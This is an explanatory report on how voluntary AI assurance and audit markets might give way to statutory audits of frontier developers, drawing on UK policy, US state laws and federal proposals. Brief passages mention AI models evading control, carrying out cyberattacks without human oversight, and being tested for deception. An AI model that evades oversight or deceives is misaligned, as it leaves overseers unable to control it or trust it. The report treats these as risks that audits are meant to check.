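# Whether voluntary AI assurance can lead to legally required audits

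## AI assurance, audits and what makes an audit legally required

AI assurance is any process that gives outsiders grounds for confidence in claims about an AI system or its developer. The term covers laboratory tests of a model, reviews of a company's security, certificates and formal audits. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Frontier developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems, and they have good reason to keep some of it confidential, since details of a safeguard also help people who want to break it. Customers, insurers and governments must therefore take the developer's word or find someone they trust to examine the evidence.

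Developers mostly decide whether anyone assesses their AI systems. They choose the assessor and negotiate the contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results. Several US states have begun to legislate on these assessments. It is unclear whether the standards, firms and practices developed for voluntary assessments can become a market in which the law requires audits, as it does for the accounts of listed companies. The answer depends largely on what "audit" and "requires" mean, and people in the field use both words loosely.

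### The three parties to an audit

Accountants have settled who takes part in an audit. *Three-party relationship*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), names a responsible party, a practitioner and users. The responsible party is accountable for what is being examined, so in an AI audit it is the developer. The practitioner is the auditor. The users are those who rely on the auditor's report, such as a hospital choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy or a state attorney general.

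Either the responsible party or the users may hire the auditor. In practice the developer usually does, so the company being audited pays its own auditor. Accountants accept the same arrangement and try to limit the conflict of interest with rules on independence.

The users of an audit report are harder to identify in AI than in accounting. An auditor of company accounts can write with an investor in mind, but a published report on a frontier AI developer may have readers with quite different concerns, such as a hospital worried about wrong answers, an insurer worried about large claims, or a state worried about catastrophes. ICAEW advises practitioners to accept work for unidentified users only if they can identify a typical one, because otherwise they may be unable to tell which criteria are suitable.

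The meaning of "third party" also varies. In *Going pro?*, a study based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use it only for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review. They call a hired outside auditor a second party, though they concede that the distinction is often unclear. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) apply "third party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Legislators generally mean an outside firm that the developer hires, so a "third-party audit" in a statute may be what Groves and colleagues call a second-party audit.

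### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and accreditation

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. In its published safety framework, the developer has promised that before each release its staff will measure how much the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it will hold back any model that scores above a set limit.

An *evaluation* tests what the model can do or how it behaves. An outside laboratory might ask the model 200 questions about weapons-related biology and report that it answered 70 correctly. The laboratory would not have judged whether 70 is too many, and it might not know what the company did with the result.

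*Verification* means checking whether a particular claim is true. For example, a developer might claim to have run a test before release, on the version of the model that customers now use. Someone with access to the test logs and release records can confirm or refute that without testing the model again.

An *audit* is an independent examination, against stated criteria and with access to non-public evidence, that ends in a signed conclusion. The auditor of this developer would take the whole framework as the criteria, read the logs, interview the safety staff, perhaps commission a fresh evaluation, and sign a statement on whether the company kept its promises. Evaluation and verification are both parts of an audit. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing in terms of the same two activities, plus "deep, secure access to non-public information", and grade audits on four AI Assurance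 Levels by how much confidence they can give.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines *certification* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The developer could seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. The certificate would cover the company's management routines but not the model's knowledge of biology. People also call individual auditors "certified" when they have passed a course or an examination.

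*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent. The firm that issues our developer's certificate might receive it, but the developer itself would not. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a pilot in which UKAS, the national accreditation body, assesses organizations that want to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

The distinction between compliance and adequacy applies across these terms. A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer did what a law, or its own framework, prescribes, while an *adequacy assessment* checks whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer with a lax framework can pass the first and fail the second. The auditor in the example could find that the company ran every test and kept to its own line, even if that line was far too high.

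Not everyone in the field accepts these definitions. Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed, especially those from financial services, objected to casual use of "audit" because the word has a specific regulatory meaning. Others found the word useful for selling assurance to clients. For Kim and colleagues, an audit looks back at a system's outcomes and tends to be punitive, while assurance also examines the process of building the system and is meant to improve it. A compliance audit of company procedures doesn't fit neatly into either category. The accountants' stricter sense is more useful for legislation, because a legal duty to be audited achieves little if a company can satisfy it with any friendly test of a model.

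### Voluntary, required in practice, required by statute

An audit is voluntary when a developer can decline it without significant consequences. A large assurance industry can exist even when audits are voluntary. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies sell AI assurance goods and services there, about 80 of them specialists.

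An audit becomes a de facto requirement when no statute requires it but customers, insurers or courts put developers without one at a serious disadvantage. A hospital group might refuse to buy a model that lacks a current audit report. An insurer might exclude AI-related harm from a policy until it sees one. After an accident, a developer without an audit might struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues hope that such pressures will spread auditing, and they urge governments to include audit requirements in their own purchasing rules. However, a purchasing rule binds only companies that want the contract, and a developer may be able to refuse all demands for an audit if buyers cannot do without its product.

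When a statute requires an audit, a company can no longer choose to refuse it and accept the commercial consequences. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to impose such a duty on frontier developers. An older, narrower law, New York City's Local Law 144, requires bias audits of hiring algorithms.

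A law that regulates auditors does not by itself require anyone to be audited, though news reports often confuse the two. In September 2026 California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) called "new audit requirements". These requirements apply to auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered firms from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to the enacted text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), developers are expressly not required to engage one or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

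The opposite gap is also possible. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but doesn't require an outside audit. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but that provision was removed to address opponents' concerns.

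### What a required audit market needs

ICAEW's *The five elements* breaks an assurance engagement into its parts, including the three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria and enough evidence to support a conclusion. These parts describe an engagement that somebody has already commissioned and whose conclusion somebody will care about. A market with compulsory audits can't rely on either condition, so it also needs a legal duty to commission the audit and a consequence that follows from its conclusion. The resulting test has five parts.

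1. A duty to be audited. A law has to settle who needs an audit and how often. The threshold matters as much as the duty: Illinois's requirement, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, reaches developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, so a small company with an equally capable model could escape it.

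2. Criteria to audit against. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The model is acceptably safe" would fail, since two competent auditors could read the same evidence and disagree. "The company tested the release version before release" is much easier to apply, although it leaves out most of what anyone wants to know. The UK government found in 2025 that technical standards for AI systems, and for the people who assure them, were still under development. A legislature can get round the shortage by telling auditors to use the developer's own framework, as Illinois does according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but criteria that the audited company wrote for itself are hard to call neutral.

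3. Qualified and independent auditors. The practitioners in Groves and colleagues' study thought the work needed technical fluency, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, and doubted that one person would have all of it in depth. Independence also means that auditors do not mark their own work. A firm that helps a developer design its safety controls in spring should not be judging them in autumn. Counts of "assurance" companies can mislead on this point, because many sell software or advice. Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, found only a handful of companies offering independent audits to makers of automated-decision tools.

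4. Access to evidence. Depending on the service, an assessor may need anything from a few policy documents to the inner workings of the model. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often cannot get what they need; clients worry about commercial secrets, and some do not know what they ought to hand over. A voluntary auditor who meets a refusal can complain or walk away. A statute can give the auditor a right to the material, with rules to protect it.

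5. A consequence for a bad result. Somebody with the power to act must learn of the failure and have a reason to respond, whether by a fine, a cancelled contract or a dearer insurance policy. This part of the test is easy to overlook, because an audit can be thorough and still end in a drawer. Even the Illinois law, DLA Piper (2026) points out, gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report.

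Voluntary practice can produce criteria, train auditors and get companies used to opening their files. Customers and insurers can impose some consequences. But only a legislature, or a regulator using powers a legislature has granted, can make audits a legal duty. A flourishing voluntary market could therefore persist for years without audits becoming compulsory, and a legislature could require audits before anyone is competent to carry them out.

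### The main positions

The UK government would build the voluntary market first, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework, and thinks it may be too early to set up a regulated professional body. Brundage and colleagues would use procurement and insurance to make audits hard to avoid, and would create a new body to oversee the auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach of making developers disclose their practices while the state builds its capacity to check them. Others want the law to require audits now. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, and a bill reported in December in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) would go further in California. Business opponents reply that the field is not ready. Citizen Portal reported that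 Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, at a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, called even a register of auditors "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging them.

Much of this disagreement is about whether standards or legal obligations should come first. Bennett assumes that standards must come first, and that a register without them will make bad auditors look respectable. The opposing view is that audit firms will not invest in standards or staff until they can count on clients, so a mandate would, in Miller's word, "jumpstart" the industry. The same question arose in financial auditing and safety inspection, and their histories bear on which view is right.

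The positions also differ on how much auditing the market will demand without regulation. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed expected both regulation and commercial pressure to drive the profession's growth. If governments hold back, that growth will depend on commercial pressure alone, and buyers may settle for something cheaper than an audit.

People have reason to value compliance audits if they think developers' frameworks are broadly sound and the danger is that companies will ignore them. Those who think the frameworks are weak will want adequacy assessments, which require criteria that hardly exist yet and auditors willing to tell a paying client that its safeguards are poor.

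Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors are becoming central to plans for frontier AI while the systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, and they want continuous monitoring between periodic reviews. An annual audit, the interval Illinois chose, could be accurate when the auditor signs it but describe a model that customers no longer use by the time they read it.

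## The case for building a voluntary audit market first

Methods for assessing frontier AI change quickly, and few people know how to use them. Some governments, companies and researchers therefore want a market for audits to develop before any law requires them.

Suppose an insurer asks an AI developer for an outside assessment before it will write a policy. The first auditor has to work out what to test, which records to ask for and how to keep them secure, and the developer's fee pays for that work. The next job goes faster because the auditor already has a method and a few trained staff. Once several firms have done dozens of these jobs, their procedures start to converge, and a standards body can write them down. Professional institutes can then teach the standard and examine people on it. If a legislature later wants to make audits compulsory, its statute can refer to an existing standard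 and a register of people who know how to apply it.

A legislature that requires audits before a voluntary market has developed has to guess what will work. It might write a poor method into law, and changing it can take years, or it might require audits that nobody is competent to perform. Companies would then hire whoever was available, and the public might trust audits that meant very little. Mistakes do less harm in a voluntary market because a client who gets a useless report can hire a different auditor next time.

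Some supporters of a voluntary start expect a legal requirement to follow, while others present voluntary checks as an alternative to regulation. A later mandate could still use the auditors and standards those checks produce.

### The UK roadmap

In September 2025 the UK government published a plan that covers every step toward legally required audits except the legal requirement itself. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was concerned that buyers could not tell good assurance from bad. Assurance workers could already earn certificates, but none came from an organization accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report that found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

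Officials considered assessing the people who do the work, the methods they use or the firms that employ them.

Assessing individual auditors means building a profession. An AI auditor could earn a certificate through training, or join a professional register by showing that they already have the skills. The UK Cyber Security Council has set a precedent by writing a standard of competence that helps employers judge who has the right skills.

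Process certification would give a quality mark to an assurance method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. Part of DSIT's evidence against it came from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In a 2021 survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided the scheme because of the cost. Officials also feared that a quality mark would suggest agreement on best practice where none existed, and that firms would find it harder to update a method after certification.

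Under accreditation, UKAS would assess the firm, but it needs a standard to do so. DSIT found few suitable standards, and the services on sale varied so much that it saw little prospect of writing general requirements.

DSIT chose to build a profession because it judged the market too young to benefit fully from process certification or accreditation. The choice suits a field whose methods quickly become outdated, since a trained person can probably learn a new test more easily than a firm can recertify a procedure. But DSIT acknowledged that a profession needs courses and qualifications. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

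A consortium of professional bodies and standards organizations would do most of the work. In its first year, it would write a voluntary code of ethics, draft a skills framework and map the information that assessors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors, since auditing is more mature than most of the assurance market. DSIT also promised £11 million for new methods through an AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The plan does not require any company to have its AI assessed. Even for clients who refuse to share information, DSIT proposed best-practice guidelines and said only that it would later "explore levers" to put them into effect.

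The economic case rests on a forecast. The UK government estimated the assurance market's gross value added (roughly, what firms produce minus what they buy in) at £1.01 billion in 2024 and said it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption come down. That implies growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Sue Daley of the trade association techUK has given a lower forecast of six-fold growth over a decade, or roughly £6 billion. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* includes both forecasts without reconciling them.

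The number of firms is also unclear. The minister's foreword to the roadmap cites more than 524 companies in the market, while the introduction gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms. DSIT described third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

DSIT also found that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. This counts against the voluntary argument, because in the insurer example clients' fees pay for the auditor to develop a method. DSIT evidently expected fees to fall short, at least for highly capable systems, and offered public money to cover part of the gap.

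Since then the government and its partners have mostly been setting up organizations. The consortium launched in June 2026 for an initial term of one year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In September the consortium was still working on the code, the skills framework and the information map, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

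Most of the £11 million innovation fund seems to have gone into measurement. In January 2026 the government invested £10.5 million in a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, called a central pillar of the fund. The contract notice, Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement*, shows that the contract was awarded directly to NPL for an estimated four years. If the £10.5 million comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 remains for everyone else. DSIT had planned to open the fund to applicants in spring 2026, but the agenda for techUK's September meeting still included a discussion of what the fund should prioritize "as it opens for applications".

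It is too early to call the plan a failure, since the consortium was only three months old in September. A measurement centre may also be a sensible first purchase, because auditors can't compare the safety of two systems without agreed ways to measure it. techUK already sees demand rising from investors doing due diligence, insurers deciding what to cover and procurement teams writing contracts. It gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many buyers want an audit and how many would accept a completed questionnaire.

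### Regulatory markets and independent verification

British officials concentrated on who is fit to assess AI. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, were more interested in who should write the rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI in detail, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They propose that governments decide the outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would then choose a regulator and pay for its services.

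For example, a government might limit medical chatbots to giving dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000. One private regulator might test every new version on thousands of simulated patients. Another might monitor samples of real conversations and order changes when something went wrong. Either method would be acceptable as long as the regulator's clients stayed within the limit, and a regulator whose clients kept exceeding it would lose its licence. Regulators would have a reason to look for cheaper and less intrusive methods, and the government would not have to rewrite the law whenever the technology changed.

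Hadfield and Clark would have governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services, leaving them only the choice of supplier. Fathom, an American nonprofit, campaigns for a voluntary version, which it describes in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. A state or federal government would set safety goals and authorize independent verification organizations (IVOs) to develop technical criteria for meeting them. Companies could choose whether to apply to an IVO for a seal of approval. California's SB 813 follows the same general model.

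Fathom made its proposal while Congress was debating a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. It rejected the choice between leaving AI to Congress, which it thought too slow, and leaving it to the states, whose conflicting rules might ruin small developers. Under its plan, experts would write and keep revising the criteria. States could recognize each other's results, as they do with driver's licences, and a federal authority such as NIST, the US standards institute, could later take over setting goals. Fathom cites precedents including Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified consumer products such as smoke alarms in the twentieth century.

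A company that finds every private regulator too strict must still pick one under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, but it can decline them all under Fathom's voluntary one. An IVO therefore has to persuade each client that its seal is worth the fee and the risk of failing. Fathom expects safer companies to gain an advantage with customers, and suggests that states could add to the reward by protecting verified companies from some lawsuits. Without a substantial reward, the companies most in need of checking have little reason to apply.

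### Virginia and Connecticut

Both states took up the IVO model in the spring of 2026. As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have let organizations apply to a state agency for a licence to verify AI models, according to the summary in VPAP's *VITA; artificial intelligence, framework, independent verification organizations* (2026). Legislators cut it back to a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gives the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a framework would cost. It must examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. The state added $25,000 to the commission's budget for the work, according to Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification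 Organizations* (2026). The law creates no verifiers and gives AI companies no duties or benefits.

Connecticut went further with Section 47 of HB 5222, which sets up a voluntary pilot from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. During the pilot, the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* described it as the first state system of third-party safety testing for AI products.

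Under Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each would-be verifier names the harms it will check for and proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, along with a way to measure it and a target. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. Two approved verifiers could therefore hold companies to different standards for the same harm, without the state setting a standard itself. Fathom, which supports the law, describes a different division of labour in its announcement, with the state setting safety goals and the verifiers developing technical criteria.

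A verified company gets a modest legal benefit. If someone sues it for personal injury or property damage, it can present its verification as evidence, provided the harm falls within what the verifier checked. A jury could still give that evidence little weight. The company cannot use its verification to defend against an enforcement case brought by the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make the corrections the verifier required.

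The department has more power over the verifiers than over the AI companies. It can suspend or remove a verifier if the verifier's methods prove ineffective or misleading, or if a model it verified causes the kind of harm it claimed to guard against and that harm exposes a serious flaw in its methods. Each verifier must send the department data and an annual report. It must also reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new intended use, which at least addresses the problem of outdated certificates.

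The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and a policy institute at the University of Connecticut must report to legislators a month later. The evaluators may consider how many companies took part, whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm, how it affected innovation, and whether the state should continue, expand or modify it or make it permanent. The list doesn't mention compulsory verification, and although a recommendation to "expand" the pilot might include it, nobody is required to consider it. The evidence will also be limited, since the pilot will have existed for only 15 months and part of that time will be spent choosing verifiers.

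### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). His scheme would start as voluntary, with a legal requirement as its second stage. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA is an industry-funded organization that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to be FINRA members.

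Hassabis proposes that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks and count any organization with a model above the thresholds as a "Frontier Lab", a status that companies could not decline. At first, these labs would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous capabilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology, and perhaps for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. This rule could also apply to foreign and open models, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

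So joining would never be optional in the usual sense, and cooperation would be optional only temporarily. Hassabis thinks the change "could quickly follow" success, but he gives no date and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had succeeded.

The compulsory part of Hassabis's plan would also be narrower than an audit, because a model could pass its tests even if the company had broken promises about security or staffing. Hassabis would encourage labs to vet key personnel, maintain strong cybersecurity and fund safety research, but he doesn't mention anyone outside the labs checking whether they do. Third-party auditors would mainly help with assessments and new benchmarks.

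Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have his proposed body operating before the end of the year and believed the other major lab leaders broadly agreed. Three days after he published the proposal, according to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the FINRA template. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to skip the voluntary stage and have a federal agency that can block a model's release from the day the agency opens. Under Hassabis's plan, a lab with an alarming model could legally release it during the voluntary stage without showing it to anyone.

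### From available to required

A good supply of auditors doesn't by itself lead a legislature to require audits. The UK government says Britain's AI assurance market is larger, relative to economic activity, than those of the United States, Germany and France. Yet Britain has no general AI law, while Illinois legislated for audits without waiting for a mature profession. This comparison suggests that lawmakers also respond to things other than the state of the market, though two cases can't prove it, and Illinois legislators did have some voluntary practice to draw on.

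Alarm is probably one of them. The Trump administration had favoured a laissez-faire approach to AI until what Axios calls "the Mythos scare", which concerned an Anthropic model. Hassabis described his later talks with officials as very positive. Starting with a voluntary market can still make sense. If governments act mainly when something frightens them, they will act in a hurry, and they will do better if competent auditors and tested methods already exist.

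Companies may also come to want a requirement, because a developer that already pays for audits has a reason to want its competitors to pay too. But voluntary pilots are hard to learn from, since developers that expect to fail have a reason to stay away. Connecticut's verifiers will mostly see companies that chose to apply and were willing to share their records. A method that works well on those companies may fail on companies that do as little as the law allows, and a mandate exists largely for that second group.

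A voluntary scheme could give opponents of a mandate an argument for delay. Fathom promotes IVOs as an alternative to "command and control" regulation, and a legislator might therefore treat them as a substitute for required audits. In Connecticut, legislators who dislike compulsory audits can ask colleagues to wait for the evaluation in 2029 or the end of the pilot in 2031. The end date has already moved once. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) shows that SB 5, a broader AI bill, contained a similar pilot that would have finished in June 2030. HB 5222 later replaced that pilot. In Hassabis's scheme, labs that feared the second stage could keep asking for more proof that the tests were robust.

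There is little evidence so far that any of this has happened. Legislators weaken bills even without a voluntary scheme. California dropped independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and Virginia replaced a proposal to license verifiers with a study of them. Connecticut also adopted binding whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers in SB 5, so its legislators did not treat voluntary verification as a reason to leave those companies unregulated.

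Supporters of a voluntary start can reply that their critics are comparing a pilot with a mandate that most legislatures would never pass. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, the Connecticut Business and Industry Association listed even the voluntary pilot among its concerns. If an optional scheme worries business groups, the practical alternative may be no scheme at all. A pilot would at least leave a record of which methods worked and how many companies took part. Supporters can add that a premature mandate might cause a longer delay than any pilot, because legislators who have seen expensive and useless audits may not want to try again.

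There is a good case for using a voluntary market to prepare for compulsory audits, but it leaves open how the audits would become law. Connecticut's act and Hassabis's proposal both depend on somebody deciding later to make the checks compulsory. Illinois fixed the date in advance and gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare. A legislature could combine the two approaches in a statute that sets up a voluntary pilot, fixes the date when audits become compulsory, and specifies who may postpone that date and on what grounds. Audit firms could then hire staff knowing they would have clients, and developers would have a reason to help write the standards while they were still easy to change.

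## The case for requiring audits by statute

Supporters of a legal requirement doubt that voluntary audits will ever cover the developers that most need checking, because a company that has skipped its own safety tests has a strong reason to avoid an audit.

Buyers may not put enough pressure on frontier model developers to get audited, because they often have no direct stake in catastrophic risks. Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process by which voluntary disclosure can spread through a market. If careful developers publish audit reports, buyers grow suspicious of those that don't, so the next most careful developer gets an audit too, and this continues until only the worst companies stay silent. The process depends on buyers who understand the reports and who would themselves suffer from a bad product. A software company that uses a model to write code loses little if the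 same model would help a stranger make a nerve agent, because the harm would probably fall on other people. The company therefore has no obvious reason to pay more for an audited model.

A developer can also end voluntary access whenever it wants. An outside laboratory that publishes an embarrassing result may get less time with the next model, or none, and its staff know this when they decide how to word their findings. A legal right of access would remove that threat, though a developer could still look for a more agreeable auditor the following year.

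Supporters also expect audit firms to hold back investment until they can count on clients. A statute with a start date lets firms estimate how many clients there will be and when those clients must hire an auditor.

### Who supports a mandate

Illinois legislators from both parties accepted this case. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Both houses had passed the finished bill by 29 May 2026, less than three weeks after the first amendment, dated 11 May. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had already proposed third-party audits of large frontier developers in a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence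 Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

Scott Wisor, policy director at the advocacy group Secure AI Project, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework". His comments appear in anintent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*, which repeats them from another outlet.

The leading supporters in Congress are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both also want a single national rule. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the bill would affect only a "handful of companies".

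Some developers also favour binding rules, although their support for audits is less clear. OpenAI has endorsed the framework common to the California, New York and Illinois laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no audit, so a company can endorse the common framework without endorsing Illinois's audit requirement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases, which would be a stronger check than an audit.

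### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A research laboratory with no revenue can therefore qualify if its affiliates earn enough.

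The act concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A medical chatbot that harmed hundreds of patients through bad advice would probably fall outside the definition.

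The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frontier AI frameworks. This includes whether the developer published a framework on all ten required topics, followed it, issued a transparency report with each new model, and regularly sent the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and the auditor has no duty to judge whether they are sensible. The auditor comes closest to judging quality in a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which must cover whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

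Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, but they don't need a licence. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Detailed standards exist for auditing company accounts but not for auditing frontier AI developers, so the first auditors will partly decide what counts as "generally accepted".

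The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may choose another one next year. No clause expressly bars the auditor from also selling advice to the developer, though a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

Auditors have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. An auditor under those restrictions will struggle to keep a record that another auditor could check. The access clause also has no explicit provision for interviews with staff or direct tests of a model.

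Within 30 days of receiving the signed report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them. The act gives officials no explicit right to the full text, but it exempts any unredacted reports they hold from public-records requests. Legislators evidently expected some to reach officials, perhaps during a lawsuit.

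Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow one's own framework, so an audit report that describes a material departure from the framework can give the attorney general the basis for a case. This may also tempt developers to write vague frameworks, since a promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to break than a promise to test every model for 40 hours before release.

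The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements and paying fees to cover the state's costs. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections also begin then. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month will have almost no period of compliance to examine. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the work, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

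### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require annual compliance audits of all large frontier developers. It would also require continuing adequacy assessments of the very largest.

The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but sets thresholds for spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales, which the Illinois threshold could exclude. A "very large" developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

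Much of the compliance-audit clause matches the Illinois text almost word for word, including the rules on auditors' competence and payment. The auditor would test a developer against its own framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to set themselves easy tests. Auditors would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. A developer that published a redacted document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, so ignoring the audit duty for a year could cost $365 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

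The adequacy assessment would be the larger change. It would require a very large developer to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Under that definition, assessors can reach very different conclusions about the same model. For example, a model might have expected benefits of $50 billion a year. An assessor who puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and pass the developer. Another who puts the chance at 1 in 10 would calculate an expected loss of $100 billion and fail the developer. Assessors have no settled method for choosing between such estimates. The test also allows a model to pose more danger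 if it is more useful.

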